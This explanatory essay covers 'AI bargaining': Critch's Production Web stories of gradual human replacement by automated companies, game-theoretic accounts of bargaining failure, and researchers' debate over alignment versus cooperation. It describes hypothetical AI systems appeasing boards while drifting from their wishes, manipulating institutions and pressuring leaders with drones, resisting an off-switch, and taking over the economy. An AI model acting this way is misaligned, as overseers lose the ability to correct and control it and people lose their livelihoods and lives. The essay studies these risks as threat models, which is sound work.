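# AI bargaining: whether fair and transparent agreements can keep people from being replaced by AI systems

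## What it would mean to bargain over replacement by AI

"AI bargaining" is a loose name for methods that would help people, and AI systems acting for them, reach and keep agreements about AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch used the phrase in 2021 in a written exchange with fellow researcher Paul Christiano. Critch was worried about machines devoted to "maximally efficient investment", which reinvest everything they earn and have no plan for using any of it. He wrote that if humanity fails to stop such machines from replacing it, that will be a collective bargaining failure. He thought people were on track to fail unless researchers made significant progress on AI bargaining, which he said involves a lot of fairness and transparency.

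Replacement here means automated systems taking over people's jobs, their other roles, and eventually the resources they live on. The exchange took place beneath an essay Critch posted on 31 March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction through AI in which no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, the Production Web, automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need people.

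Critch trained as a mathematician and has worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, partly on game theory for programs that can read each other's code. Christiano led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people want, and helped develop the now standard technique of training models on human judgments of their answers. He doubted that machines that served their owners well would produce the outcome Critch described. But he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that getting to an acceptably low risk of losing control of superintelligent AI would require domestic and international coordination, so he does not oppose agreements as such.

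"Bargaining" covers at least three different situations here, and a point about one of them often fails to carry over to the others:

- People bargain with people. For example, two AI companies agree that both will keep human staff reviewing the decisions of their automated managers.
- AI systems bargain with one another on people's behalf. A builder's AI system and a steel maker's AI system settle the price and delivery date of a shipment. The builder and the steel maker are the principals, meaning the people or groups on whose behalf the systems act. How well the deal suits them depends partly on each system's alignment, which is how far it does what its principals want. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree.
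- People bargain with AI systems. Here the AI system has aims of its own and something to offer or withhold. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch: people want an AI system to accept one, and the system has reasons to resist.

Critch's remark was mainly about people failing to bargain with each other. He blamed the creators of the machines, particularly company boards that could not agree with other boards to slow down. But he also worried about bargaining between AI systems, because he thought systems serving different users could end up with outcomes that were bad for all of those users.

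### The bargaining problem

Game theorists can describe all three situations with the same simple model, called a bargaining problem. It consists of a set of feasible outcomes, which are the combinations of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. There are usually many efficient outcomes, and they can differ greatly in how much each party gets, so efficiency alone does not determine which outcome the parties choose.

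In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing an agreement. Each party's gain is its payoff under the agreement minus what it would get without one. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of these gains. This favours balance, since gains of 40 and 40 multiply to 1,600, while gains of 60 and 20 multiply to 1,200. If an agreement leaves one party no better off than it would be without one, the product is zero. Economists have proposed other rules, which can give different answers.

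Suppose a person and an AI system can divide 100 units of some resource if they work together. Without an agreement, the person would get 20 units, say from a small farm, and the AI system would get 0, because people control its electricity. If the person's share is x, the person gains x − 20 and the AI system gains 100 − x. The product (x − 20)(100 − x) is largest at x = 60, so the person gets 60 and the AI system gets 40. Each is 40 units better off than without a deal.

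Now suppose that the AI system has its own power stations and factories and would get 80 without the person, while the person no longer has the farm and would get 0. The product becomes x(20 − x), which is largest at x = 10, so the person gets 10 and the AI system gets 90. The rule and the total are the same as before, and each party still gains equally from the deal (10 each this time), but the person's share is much smaller. In general, the person's share in this example is 50 plus half the difference between the person's disagreement payoff and the AI system's. Leverage, which is a party's power to withhold something the other needs or to harm it, matters because it can change these payoffs, and someone who controls the electricity has a lot of leverage.

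A bargaining failure is an outcome that all parties like less than some agreement they could have reached. The split of 10 and 90 is not a bargaining failure, because no other division would suit both parties better. People could therefore lose what they live on in two different ways. They could miss an agreement that would have been better for everyone, which is what Critch's remark is about, or they could reach an efficient agreement from a hopeless starting position.

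The calculation also assumes that each additional unit is worth the same to the person, which is false near starvation. Suppose the person needs 15 units to survive and values only the units beyond those. With disagreement payoffs of 0 and 80, the person's share x is then the value that maximises (x − 15)(20 − x), so the person gets 17.5 units instead of 10. The Nash solution therefore responds to need, provided that the payoffs reflect it. But it can only divide the gains from agreement. If the AI system could get 90 units alone, it would accept only deals that left the person with at most 10, which is too few to survive.

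### A bargain that two companies miss

Critch's own account of how bargaining fails begins with a company board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the system is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to go ahead without meeting. Other boards do the same, though each wishes the rest would stop.

In a simple example, two companies each decide whether to keep human review of their AI systems' decisions or drop it. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

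| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A drops review | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

A does better by dropping review whether B keeps it (10 against 8) or drops it (5 against 3), and the same holds for B. Both therefore drop it and get 5 each. This is a bargaining failure in the strict sense, because each would get 8 if both kept review. The disagreement point is 5 for each company, and the Nash solution is for both to keep review, which gives each a gain of 3.

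The answer is easy to find, but companies can fail to reach it without being stupid or malicious. A bare promise does not help much, because a company that expects its competitor to keep the promise can still get 10 by breaking its own. The table also includes only the companies' payoffs. If dropping review harms customers or the public, the total loss is larger than the table shows, and the people who bear it have no part in the bargaining.

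### Why rational parties miss bargains

The standard explanations come from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon set out the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He pointed out that war destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. The same reasoning applies to a strike, a lawsuit or a race to deploy AI, as long as both sides lose something that an agreement would save.

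Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about their strength. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both sides $80. But Fearon did not think such a disagreement was enough of an explanation, because two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, and they could in principle tell each other what they know. Private information combined with a motive to lie about it stops them from doing so. Private information is what one party knows about its own strength, costs or aims and the other does not. A weak party gains from looking strong, so the other side cannot tell a strong party's truthful description of its strength from a weak party's bluff.

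Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this problem would be unusually bad between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. Test scores do not translate into odds of winning a conflict, there are no earlier conflicts to learn from, and people have little insight into how AI systems make decisions. He adds that the two sides may analyse the same data differently, and that many people may see no need to bargain because they assume AI systems will always be docile. By Fearon's strict standard, these last two problems are not private information, since neither involves a secret that one side could disclose, and that probably makes them harder to fix.

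The other standard explanation is that the parties can see a good agreement but cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon used the term "commitment problem" for any case in which a party would have reason to go back on the terms, including that of the two companies above. A narrower version matters most for replacement, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes two parties that divide a flow of benefits over time. The party that is weak now must offer the strong one enough to keep it from using its power, and part of that offer is a promise of future benefits. Once the weak party has grown strong, it may want to break the promise. If power shifts far and fast enough, it certainly will, and the party that is strong today, foreseeing this, uses its power while it still can.

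Suppose the person and the AI system from the earlier example bargain afresh every year for ten years. In the first year the disagreement payoffs are 20 for the person and 0 for the AI system. If they work together, the AI system builds its own power supply, and from then on the payoffs are 0 and 80. Under the Nash solution the person gets 60 in the first year and 10 in each of the other nine, or 150 in all. If the person refuses at the start, the AI system never builds the power supply and the person gets 20 a year, or 200 in all. So the person refuses, even though an even split every year would have given each of them 500. Offering the person all 100 units in the first year would not be enough, because it brings the person's total only to 190. The AI system would also have to promise generous shares in later years, and nothing would then force it to keep that promise.

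A small enough shift would give the person no reason to refuse. If the person's disagreement payoff stayed at 20 and the AI system's rose only to 40, the person would still get 40 in each year after the first.

Some bargains are about the shift in power itself. Goldstein's off-switch is one of them, since an AI system that accepts it becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Another is whether an AI system may improve its own abilities, since even limited permission transfers some power to it. States face the same difficulty with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

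Fearon also considered a third possibility, that some things, such as a throne, cannot be split. He found it less convincing, because parties can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

### What fairness and transparency could contribute

A shared idea of fairness could help parties choose among agreements that they all prefer to no deal. In Fearon's example, both states prefer any of 39 whole-dollar splits to war, but each wants the split that favors it most. They may each hold out until the chance of a deal is gone. If both accept a rule in advance, such as the Nash solution, which would give each $50, they have much less to fight over. The two companies have an easy case because their positions are identical. If human review cost one of them three times as much as the other, they would have to settle who compensates whom,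 and a shared idea of fairness would matter more. A party that regards the terms as fair may also be slower to reopen them, though this is a point about human psychology and may not hold for an AI system.

Transparency means that the parties can check each other's strength, intentions and compliance with the agreement. This helps with private information, since a party that can prove its strength doesn't need others to take its word for it. It also helps deter secret breaches. Suppose the two companies agree to keep review, and that either will drop it as soon as it sees that the other has. A company that cheats gains 2 in each quarter that the breach goes unnoticed and loses 3 in each quarter after that. One quarter of losses outweighs the gain if the breach is discovered after one quarter, but it takes seven quarters of losses if the breach stays hidden for ten.

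AI systems that bargain for people might be able to go further than people can, because one program can in principle read another before they agree. It is less clear how much this would reveal, because the behaviour of current AI systems depends on enormous networks of numbers, which are far harder to interpret than ordinary code.

Transparency helps much less when a party fears a shift in power. In the ten-year example, neither side hides anything. The person knows every payoff and refuses the deal because they correctly predict what the AI system will do once it is strong.

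## The view that humanity is failing at a bargain it needs

Critch argues that companies could each get roughly what they ask of their AI systems and still collectively cause human extinction. His main example is the Production Web, a story he tells in four versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many groups have powerful AI and no single one is in charge.

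In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies build it into software for managers. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, communications and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that automate less of their decision-making fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

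The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, and increasingly with each other. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. The group can now keep running without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

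People have little reason to object at this stage, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records that would have shown what the companies are doing. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A lawsuit would probably fail, because antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines do not.

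### Why it does not matter who automates first

Versions 1b and 1c end like the first. Version 1b begins with software that writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too, or lose influence. A government that wanted to shut the companies down would have to fight a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

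Critch calls what they have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when one part is disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

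In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce. If one company keeps its human managers, a faster company takes its business, and the economy automates anyway. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI system would not be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. He still wants AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction. He thinks that building such systems and reducing the competitive pressure complement each other and are arguably both necessary.

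He also gives a military example, in which two countries each build an AI system that detects attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it is attacked. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other a human team gives the order. A false alarm causes a catastrophic war either way, because the team relies on the same faulty system and has public instructions to retaliate. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, but so would an agreement that left neither country relying on this threat.

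Critch wrote all these versions himself, so their similar endings illustrate his idea but aren't evidence for it. Whether real competition works this way probably depends on the industry. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and he doesn't think every robust process is harmful. For example, he supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal to have regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks.

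### How a board gives up control

Christiano pressed Critch on a gap in the stories, which don't explain why a company would end up working against the people it was supposed to serve if its AI system does what the board wants. Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive whose board stops meeting it to save time. The board's corrections at these "alignment check-ins" had kept the system closer to what the board wanted. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely without the check-ins, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

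From then on the system follows the board's instructions, and the board is content with each decision given what its competitors are doing. But the system also makes many trade-offs that the board wishes were unnecessary. Other boards are in the same position, but neither they nor their AI systems reach a deal. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

Critch says such capable systems do not propose the deal themselves because by this point they no longer meet the board often enough to have that conversation, and because a system can serve one company well without being good at reaching agreements with others. Christiano and another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, thought a system that let this happen would have to be badly misaligned.

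Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a number that research can raise but never quite bring to 1, and he thinks it is dangerous to round a number very close to 1 up to 1. For example, 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

The conclusion depends on what the multiplication stands for. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the system's existing alignment, and nobody corrects it. About 90% remains after 1,000 decisions, about 37% after 10,000, and less than 0.01% after 100,000. If the board restores the system to full alignment after every 1,000 decisions, it never falls below about 90%. The arithmetic is therefore much more worrying for a company that has dropped its check-ins than for one that has kept them. It also doesn't apply if mistakes are independent and mostly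 harmless. A system that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, which could be tolerable unless one of them was catastrophic.

A few months earlier, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch made a similar calculation about catastrophes, imagining an operation involving AI that happens a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of the million causes a disaster such as human extinction, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't.

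### Bargains over simple goals

The companies in the Production Web negotiate with each other constantly and very well. Critch thinks alignment slips because their bargains succeed on simple objectives, such as maximising production, but fail on complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. He thinks they also fail on objectives that get in the way of production, including keeping humans in existence.

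Simple goals could be easier to bargain over. Two companies can agree on 10,000 tonnes of steel by 1 March, then weigh the delivery to check whether the supplier has kept its word. It would be much harder for them to write a contract to respect what people care about, and harder still to agree on whether one of them had broken it. Critch also cites the researcher Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share the same values may coordinate better than groups with mixed values. If so, the parts of each company or country that want only more production could easily work together while the people they are supposed to serve are still arguing about what they want.

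Complexity explains only some of what happens in the story, though. Oxygen, drinking water and farmland are all easy to measure, and a treaty could set a minimum for each. Critch and Krueger (2020) describe a similar agreement in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. In 1987, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. If automated companies failed to protect the oxygen supply, it would more likely be because protecting it reduced their production and nobody could make them accept the loss.

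Critch also described a gradual danger that no one tries to stop by bargaining. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business, but the change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and agree on limits. The group makes A more productive, until A begins to threaten B's position. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the group, so B allows a similar one to grow. The users in this story put human survival at risk, while their AI systems serve them faithfully. Fearon's explanations for war are about parties who know they have a dispute. Here the leaders never meet to negotiate, so better negotiation methods would not help unless something also warned them when to negotiate.

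In 2021 Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would keep weakening their control over their technology in this way until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at no more than about 3%. He would have given much higher figures for both three years earlier, because computer scientists had since become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These figures are his personal judgments, and his later estimates are much higher.

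### What fairness and transparency probably meant

Critch said in a parenthesis that AI bargaining involves fairness and transparency, but he did not explain this. The following is a reconstruction of what he may have meant, based on his work from the year before.

In the 2020 essay Critch scored ten research areas by how much he thought they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of them bear on bargaining:

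| Research area | What researchers in it do | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 |
| Accountability | Find ways to hold AI systems and their owners to account | 8 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7 |
| Fairness | Make the decisions of AI systems meet some definition of fairness | 6 |
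| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems to interact by trial and error | 2 |
| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 1 |

Preference learning, which is central to alignment, gets the lowest score. Critch thought companies would pay for it anyway because it helps them sell products. He also thought faster progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

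His main hope for interpretability was that it would help institutions understand each other. Companies and governments that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, which would make it harder for them to cooperate or govern the systems jointly.

Fairness seems to have mattered to him mainly as a way to prevent fights. He told one reader that people fight less when things are fairer, and that he did not much mind if researchers had not yet found the best definition of fairness. He told another that an AI system should be transparent, and visibly beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours, which adds to the competitive pressure. On this reading, a system is fair if outsiders can accept it without feeling they need to build a rival.

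Critch and Krueger make the link to bargaining more explicit. They define collaboration in overseeing AI as the exchange of reliable information and commitments, which are the two things that Fearon's explanations for war say are missing. They expect that as soon as one person or organisation can get a powerful AI system to do what it wants, others will try to share control of the system or copy it. So there will soon be many users and many systems, even if developers have only worked out how to make one system serve one user. Several of their 29 research directions read like parts of a bargaining toolkit:

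- Two teams are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each thinks it would win. A trusted service helps them agree on who is really ahead. They then merge, and the likely winner gets slightly more influence over the joint project.
- Two institutes worry about the risks the other might take. Each gives the other some control over how it uses its AI technology. The simplest version is a program that runs only after both have entered a password.
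- Several parties tell an AI system privately what they want, and it looks for a plan they can all accept. The rules ensure that nobody regrets having been honest, as in some auctions where bidders have no reason to misstate what they would pay.
- Researchers work out how much computing power and other resources a group would need to build a system that people could not stop. Groups above that level have to register and accept outside inspection.

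The last of the 29 directions is to find "human-compatible equilibria". An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no participant has a reason to leave, and a human-compatible one is guaranteed not to destroy or replace the people involved. This may be the closest thing in the document to a definition of what AI bargaining should achieve.

Critch expected technical work to help with the political problem by changing what governments can reasonably demand, though the toolkit would not solve that problem by itself. Companies can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if researchers need another ten years to find a way of meeting it, but this is harder once a method exists. This seems right for demands like outside inspection, where companies can object that inspectors would see their trade secrets. It is less obviously right for slowing down, which companies already know how to do.

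Critch and Krueger list possible side effects for each direction and do not promise that any direction will make people safer. The power to shut down a system that society depends on, for instance, would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. They present the optimistic case that people could work out such agreements when the need arose, as they did for the ozone layer. Against this, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing traders' algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned. They argue that it is wise to prepare, without deciding between the two cases.

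By 2021 Critch was more definite, and advised new researchers who worried about extinction to work on bargaining and cooperation rather than on alignment, though he did not want people like Christiano to switch. He said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. His advice therefore rests partly on a guess that companies will fund alignment work without encouragement. He also opposed leaving questions about bargaining and cooperation for future AI systems to answer, because people who had not worked on them could not check the answers.

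### A story in which the machines bargain well

Version 1d of the Production Web raises a difficulty for this programme, because it begins with a breakthrough in bargaining. A company releases free software that negotiates in ordinary language, and developers use it to build automated organisations that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut. Because better bargaining earns them more, the organisations trade for computing power and use it to improve. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, selected to make those companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company.

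Most people are delighted. One organisation builds free solar-powered homes and farms that feed people at no charge. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. Early in the second year, one of the organisations brokers an agreement among all the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, sending armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. People die out, as in the other versions.

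The three organisations reach the kind of settlement that Fearon's warring states fail to reach. Each still fortifies its sector in case of a later war, but the settlement lasts long enough to doom everyone else.

A small calculation shows why people get nothing from this. Suppose the three organisations have 120 units of land to divide and would each get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 40 units each. If people were a fourth party whose consent was needed, and they also got nothing without a deal, each party would get 30 units. But the organisations don't need people's consent, and each would lose 10 units by including them. A fair division rule protects only the parties who take part, and these organisations have no reason to include anyone who cannot withhold something they need.

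Earlier in the story, people had land, factories, regulators and nuclear weapons to bargain with, but they gave these up in deals that mostly looked good at the time. This resembles Powell's commitment problem, except that people do not foresee the shift in power and so do not refuse the deals. Critch and Krueger describe the end state as a loss of "trade leverage". They write that once machines can sustain and expand an economy alone, people would be in danger unless the leading automated corporations agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to people's economic output.

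In 2020, Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score partly because it could help machines cooperate or collude at people's expense, until machines that are "better and faster at cooperation than humans" replaced people entirely. The areas he scored highest are mostly about giving people a say in what AI systems do, or at least letting them see it. But it may be hard to advance one kind of research without the other. A method that lets two AI systems verify each other's promises would work equally well whether they promised to keep human review or to stay out of each other's third of the Earth.

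### From missed bargains to willing replacement

By 2024, the attitude of people who would not want the bargain had become central to Critch's argument. He had already described such people in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They were computer scientists who told him that their field's job was to build smarter successors that would replace humanity, and that nothing could be done about it.

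In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He gave a 35% chance to extinction from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence, meaning broadly human-level ability. The other 50% was for extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of these systems but gradually hand the economy over to AI. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. These categories do not exactly match his 2021 ones, but he had clearly become far more pessimistic about both sudden and gradual extinction.

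He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the handover and to gain power from it until AI systems replaced them too. He called their attitude "successionism". Some of them think humanity deserves to be punished, some regard AI systems as humanity's children, and others care more about their own short-term goals. He thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are enough to show that such people exist but are a poor way to measure how common they are.

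If he is right about these people, the problem is not quite a bargaining failure. In the story of the company boards, every board would prefer that they all agree to slow down. Someone who welcomes human extinction would not, so no agreement could suit everyone. A short-sighted executive might still accept a deal, since they presumably want to stay alive and get paid. The rest of humanity could agree to restrain those who refuse, but it would need laws and the power to enforce them. Better alignment would not help much, because the AI systems could be obeying people who do not mind if humanity ends.

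Critch changed his proposed remedy accordingly. He wanted the world to coordinate permanently to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Businesses in them would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and would lobby for policies that did so. He compared this to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, with humanity as the special interest group. He had co-founded a healthcare AI company, and argued that healthcare was a relatively safe place to start because neither the United States nor China would be very alarmed if the other got better at it.

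This would give people some of the leverage they lack at the end of the Production Web, but only while they can pay. A hospital company whose patients have lost their incomes has fewer customers and less influence. While it survives, it faces the same pressure as any other company to automate and buy from the cheapest automated suppliers. Governments could fund such industries by taxing the rest of the economy, as long as they could still collect the taxes. In version 1c, countries that regulated the automated companies strictly lost ground to those that did not, and high taxes could have the same effect unless most countries agreed to impose them.

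## The view that aligned AI would make new bargaining methods unnecessary

Christiano's main objection to the Production Web was that he could not see why its companies would ruin their own shareholders. Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, raised similar doubts. All three thought that most of the danger in these stories would disappear if each AI system really served the people it worked for, but none thought this would leave nothing to bargain about.

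### What an aligned company would do with its money

Christiano accepts much of Critch's picture. Competition does push companies to automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest heavily, and a company aligned with its shareholders would do the same. But he points out that this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Suppose an automated steel company reinvests everything for twenty years and grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If its AI system works for the shareholders, they now own steelworks worth $1 trillion, and they can tell the system to start paying for hospitals. The company could grow as fast as its competitors and still answer to its shareholders.

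Christiano asked Critch which decision in the story turns the company against its owners. In the story, the machines keep their factories supplied with electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. Christiano would expect an aligned system to work just as hard to secure oxygen for people.

Critch replied with the story of the board that gives up its check-ins, after which each decision looks acceptable given what competitors are doing. Christiano thinks a system that keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. He would expect to see this if alignment research had made no progress.

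Critch's text partly supports Christiano. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies only loosely aim to maximise production. Their true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for productive business practices. Christiano read this as saying directly that the companies are misaligned. Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use "misaligned". They still disagreed about which kind of research would have prevented the outcome.

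Another commenter doubted that companies are aligned with their shareholders even now, because raising the share price doesn't always benefit the people who hold the shares. Someone with $1,000 of shares in a chemical company gains $50 if the company raises its share price by 5% by no longer treating its waste water, but loses far more if the water makes them ill. An AI system that pursued the share price perfectly would make such choices more efficiently. This is a gap in Christiano's argument if companies align their AI systems with the share price, but it matters much less if the systems serve shareholders' broader interests, including their health.

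### Whether growth-minded groups have an advantage

Christiano also asked why people who care only about growth would pull ahead of people who care about human welfare but invest just as well. He thought looking after people would take very little of a competitor's resources.

Critch answered with his story of two cultures, in which a group devoted to efficient business emerges in one of them. He added that if the other culture wants more influence, the easiest way to get it is often to invest in such groups or copy them. The groups then spread through both cultures and cooperate easily because they all want the same thing.

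Christiano replied that this assumes the group was already better at gaining influence, which is what Critch needed to explain. He asked for an example in which American and Chinese makers of some product cooperate better than their two countries do. An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose business to them. If it sold the methods for as much as it could get, it would be doing what the United States would want.

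Critch suggested that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both would benefit. That seems possible, but it does not show that companies devoted to production would be better at making such deals than companies that serve people. An AI system aligned with its owners could negotiate the same discount. Christiano's argument is stronger here, although Critch's story could still happen if the systems that negotiate fastest are also the hardest to align.

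### A hundred systems that are mostly aligned

Another example in the discussion supports Critch's side more strongly. In it, two AI systems each put a weight of 0.9 on human values and 0.1 on their own control of resources, yet they compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in a larger group. There are 100 such systems, and human welfare starts at 100. Each system can take 10 units of resources from the others in a way that lowers human welfare by 1. By its own standards, it gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the resources and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the harm to people, so it goes ahead. All the others do the same, and human welfare falls to 0. Because the systems only took resources from each other, their average gain is zero, and the harm to people leaves each one 0.9 × 100 = 90 worse off by its own standards.

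This is a bargaining failure, and either an enforceable agreement to stop or slightly better alignment would prevent it. If the weight on human values were 0.92, a system would gain 0.8 and lose 0.92 by taking the resources, so none would take them. But the required weight rises with the number of competitors. With 1,000 systems that each do a tenth of the damage, it is just over 0.99. How much alignment is enough therefore depends partly on how many other systems are competing and what they can agree on, which supports Critch's refusal to round a high number up to 1.

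The commenter who proposed the example also saw weaknesses in it. A system designed to do what people would approve of would join the race only if it expected them to approve. Systems that are bad at bargaining may also be bad at acquiring resources, and so might never become powerful enough to do so much harm.

### Leaving the bargaining to the machines

Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the management software and automated organisations in Critch's stories were not aligned with their users. She agreed that a world with many AI systems could raise extra technical problems. Systems that serve different people might interact in ways that are bad for all those people. A system that serves several people needs some way to balance their wishes. Aligned systems may also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so making them safe must not make them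 less capable. She suspected this last condition was impossible to meet fully, and that aligned systems would need a head start. But she did not think Critch's stories were about any of these problems.

Critch replied that he was asking only for more work in existing areas such as fairness and transparency, not for a new kind of research.

Kosoy then restated his argument in a form she thought had merit. Making a system safer makes it somewhat less capable, so competition pushes uncooperative systems away from safety. Systems designed to cooperate could agree to stay safe. They would also make more profitable deals, so companies would want them, and regulators would only need to deal with the few that irrationally refused.

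She still saw a weakness. Once people have aligned systems, they can ask those systems to design cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system has a reason to become cooperative if it thinks there is a small chance others will do the same. In the earlier example of two companies, each gets 8 if both keep human review and 5 if both drop it. If A's system keeps review only when B's does, A gets 8 with a willing partner and 5 with an unwilling one. Even a 5% chance of a willing partner raises A's expected payoff from 5 to 5.15.

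This works only if each system can check what the other will do before acting. Otherwise A may keep review while B drops it, which leaves A with 3. Kosoy thought it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation, but she wanted more research before relying on that. Critch opposed leaving such questions to AI systems whose answers people could not check.

Shulman also expected capable aligned systems to do this research themselves. But he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people still developing the technology, when there would be no aligned systems to help them reach an agreement.

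### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman's own argument starts from the claim that a few governments hold most of the power. In 2021 he put the world economy at more than $130 trillion, with more than $40 trillion in the United States, its NATO allies and Japan (more than $20 trillion of it in the United States alone) and more than $14 trillion in China. Together, these countries had about two fifths of the total. Their share was probably larger, because his world total appears to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries while his figure for China does not. He added that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

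These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman imagines that each has AI advisers honest enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe. The advisers warn the leaders that they and everyone else will die, and help each government stop any AI company or system in its country that tries to overthrow it. The leading powers are few enough to negotiate a slowdown with each other, and strong enough to give up a lot for it and still stay ahead of everyone else. He expects them to treat the danger more like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, than like climate change, where much of the benefit of one country's restraint goes to others.

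Critch replied that the change might be too gradual to prompt the leaders to meet. But a good adviser should notice gradual changes that busy people miss. The decline Critch describes would continue only if the advisers missed it, the leaders ignored the advisers, or the leaders believed them and still failed to agree.

One commenter described how advisers might miss the danger. In this scenario, loyal military systems that handle threats badly persuade their governments, in good faith, to commit to automatic retaliation, and a war starts that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, and thought that systems this powerful would be able to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well elsewhere. If leaders could tell that it was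 incompetent, that might be only because researchers had already studied how AI systems behave in conflicts. The safety Shulman expects could then depend partly on a kind of research whose value he doubts.

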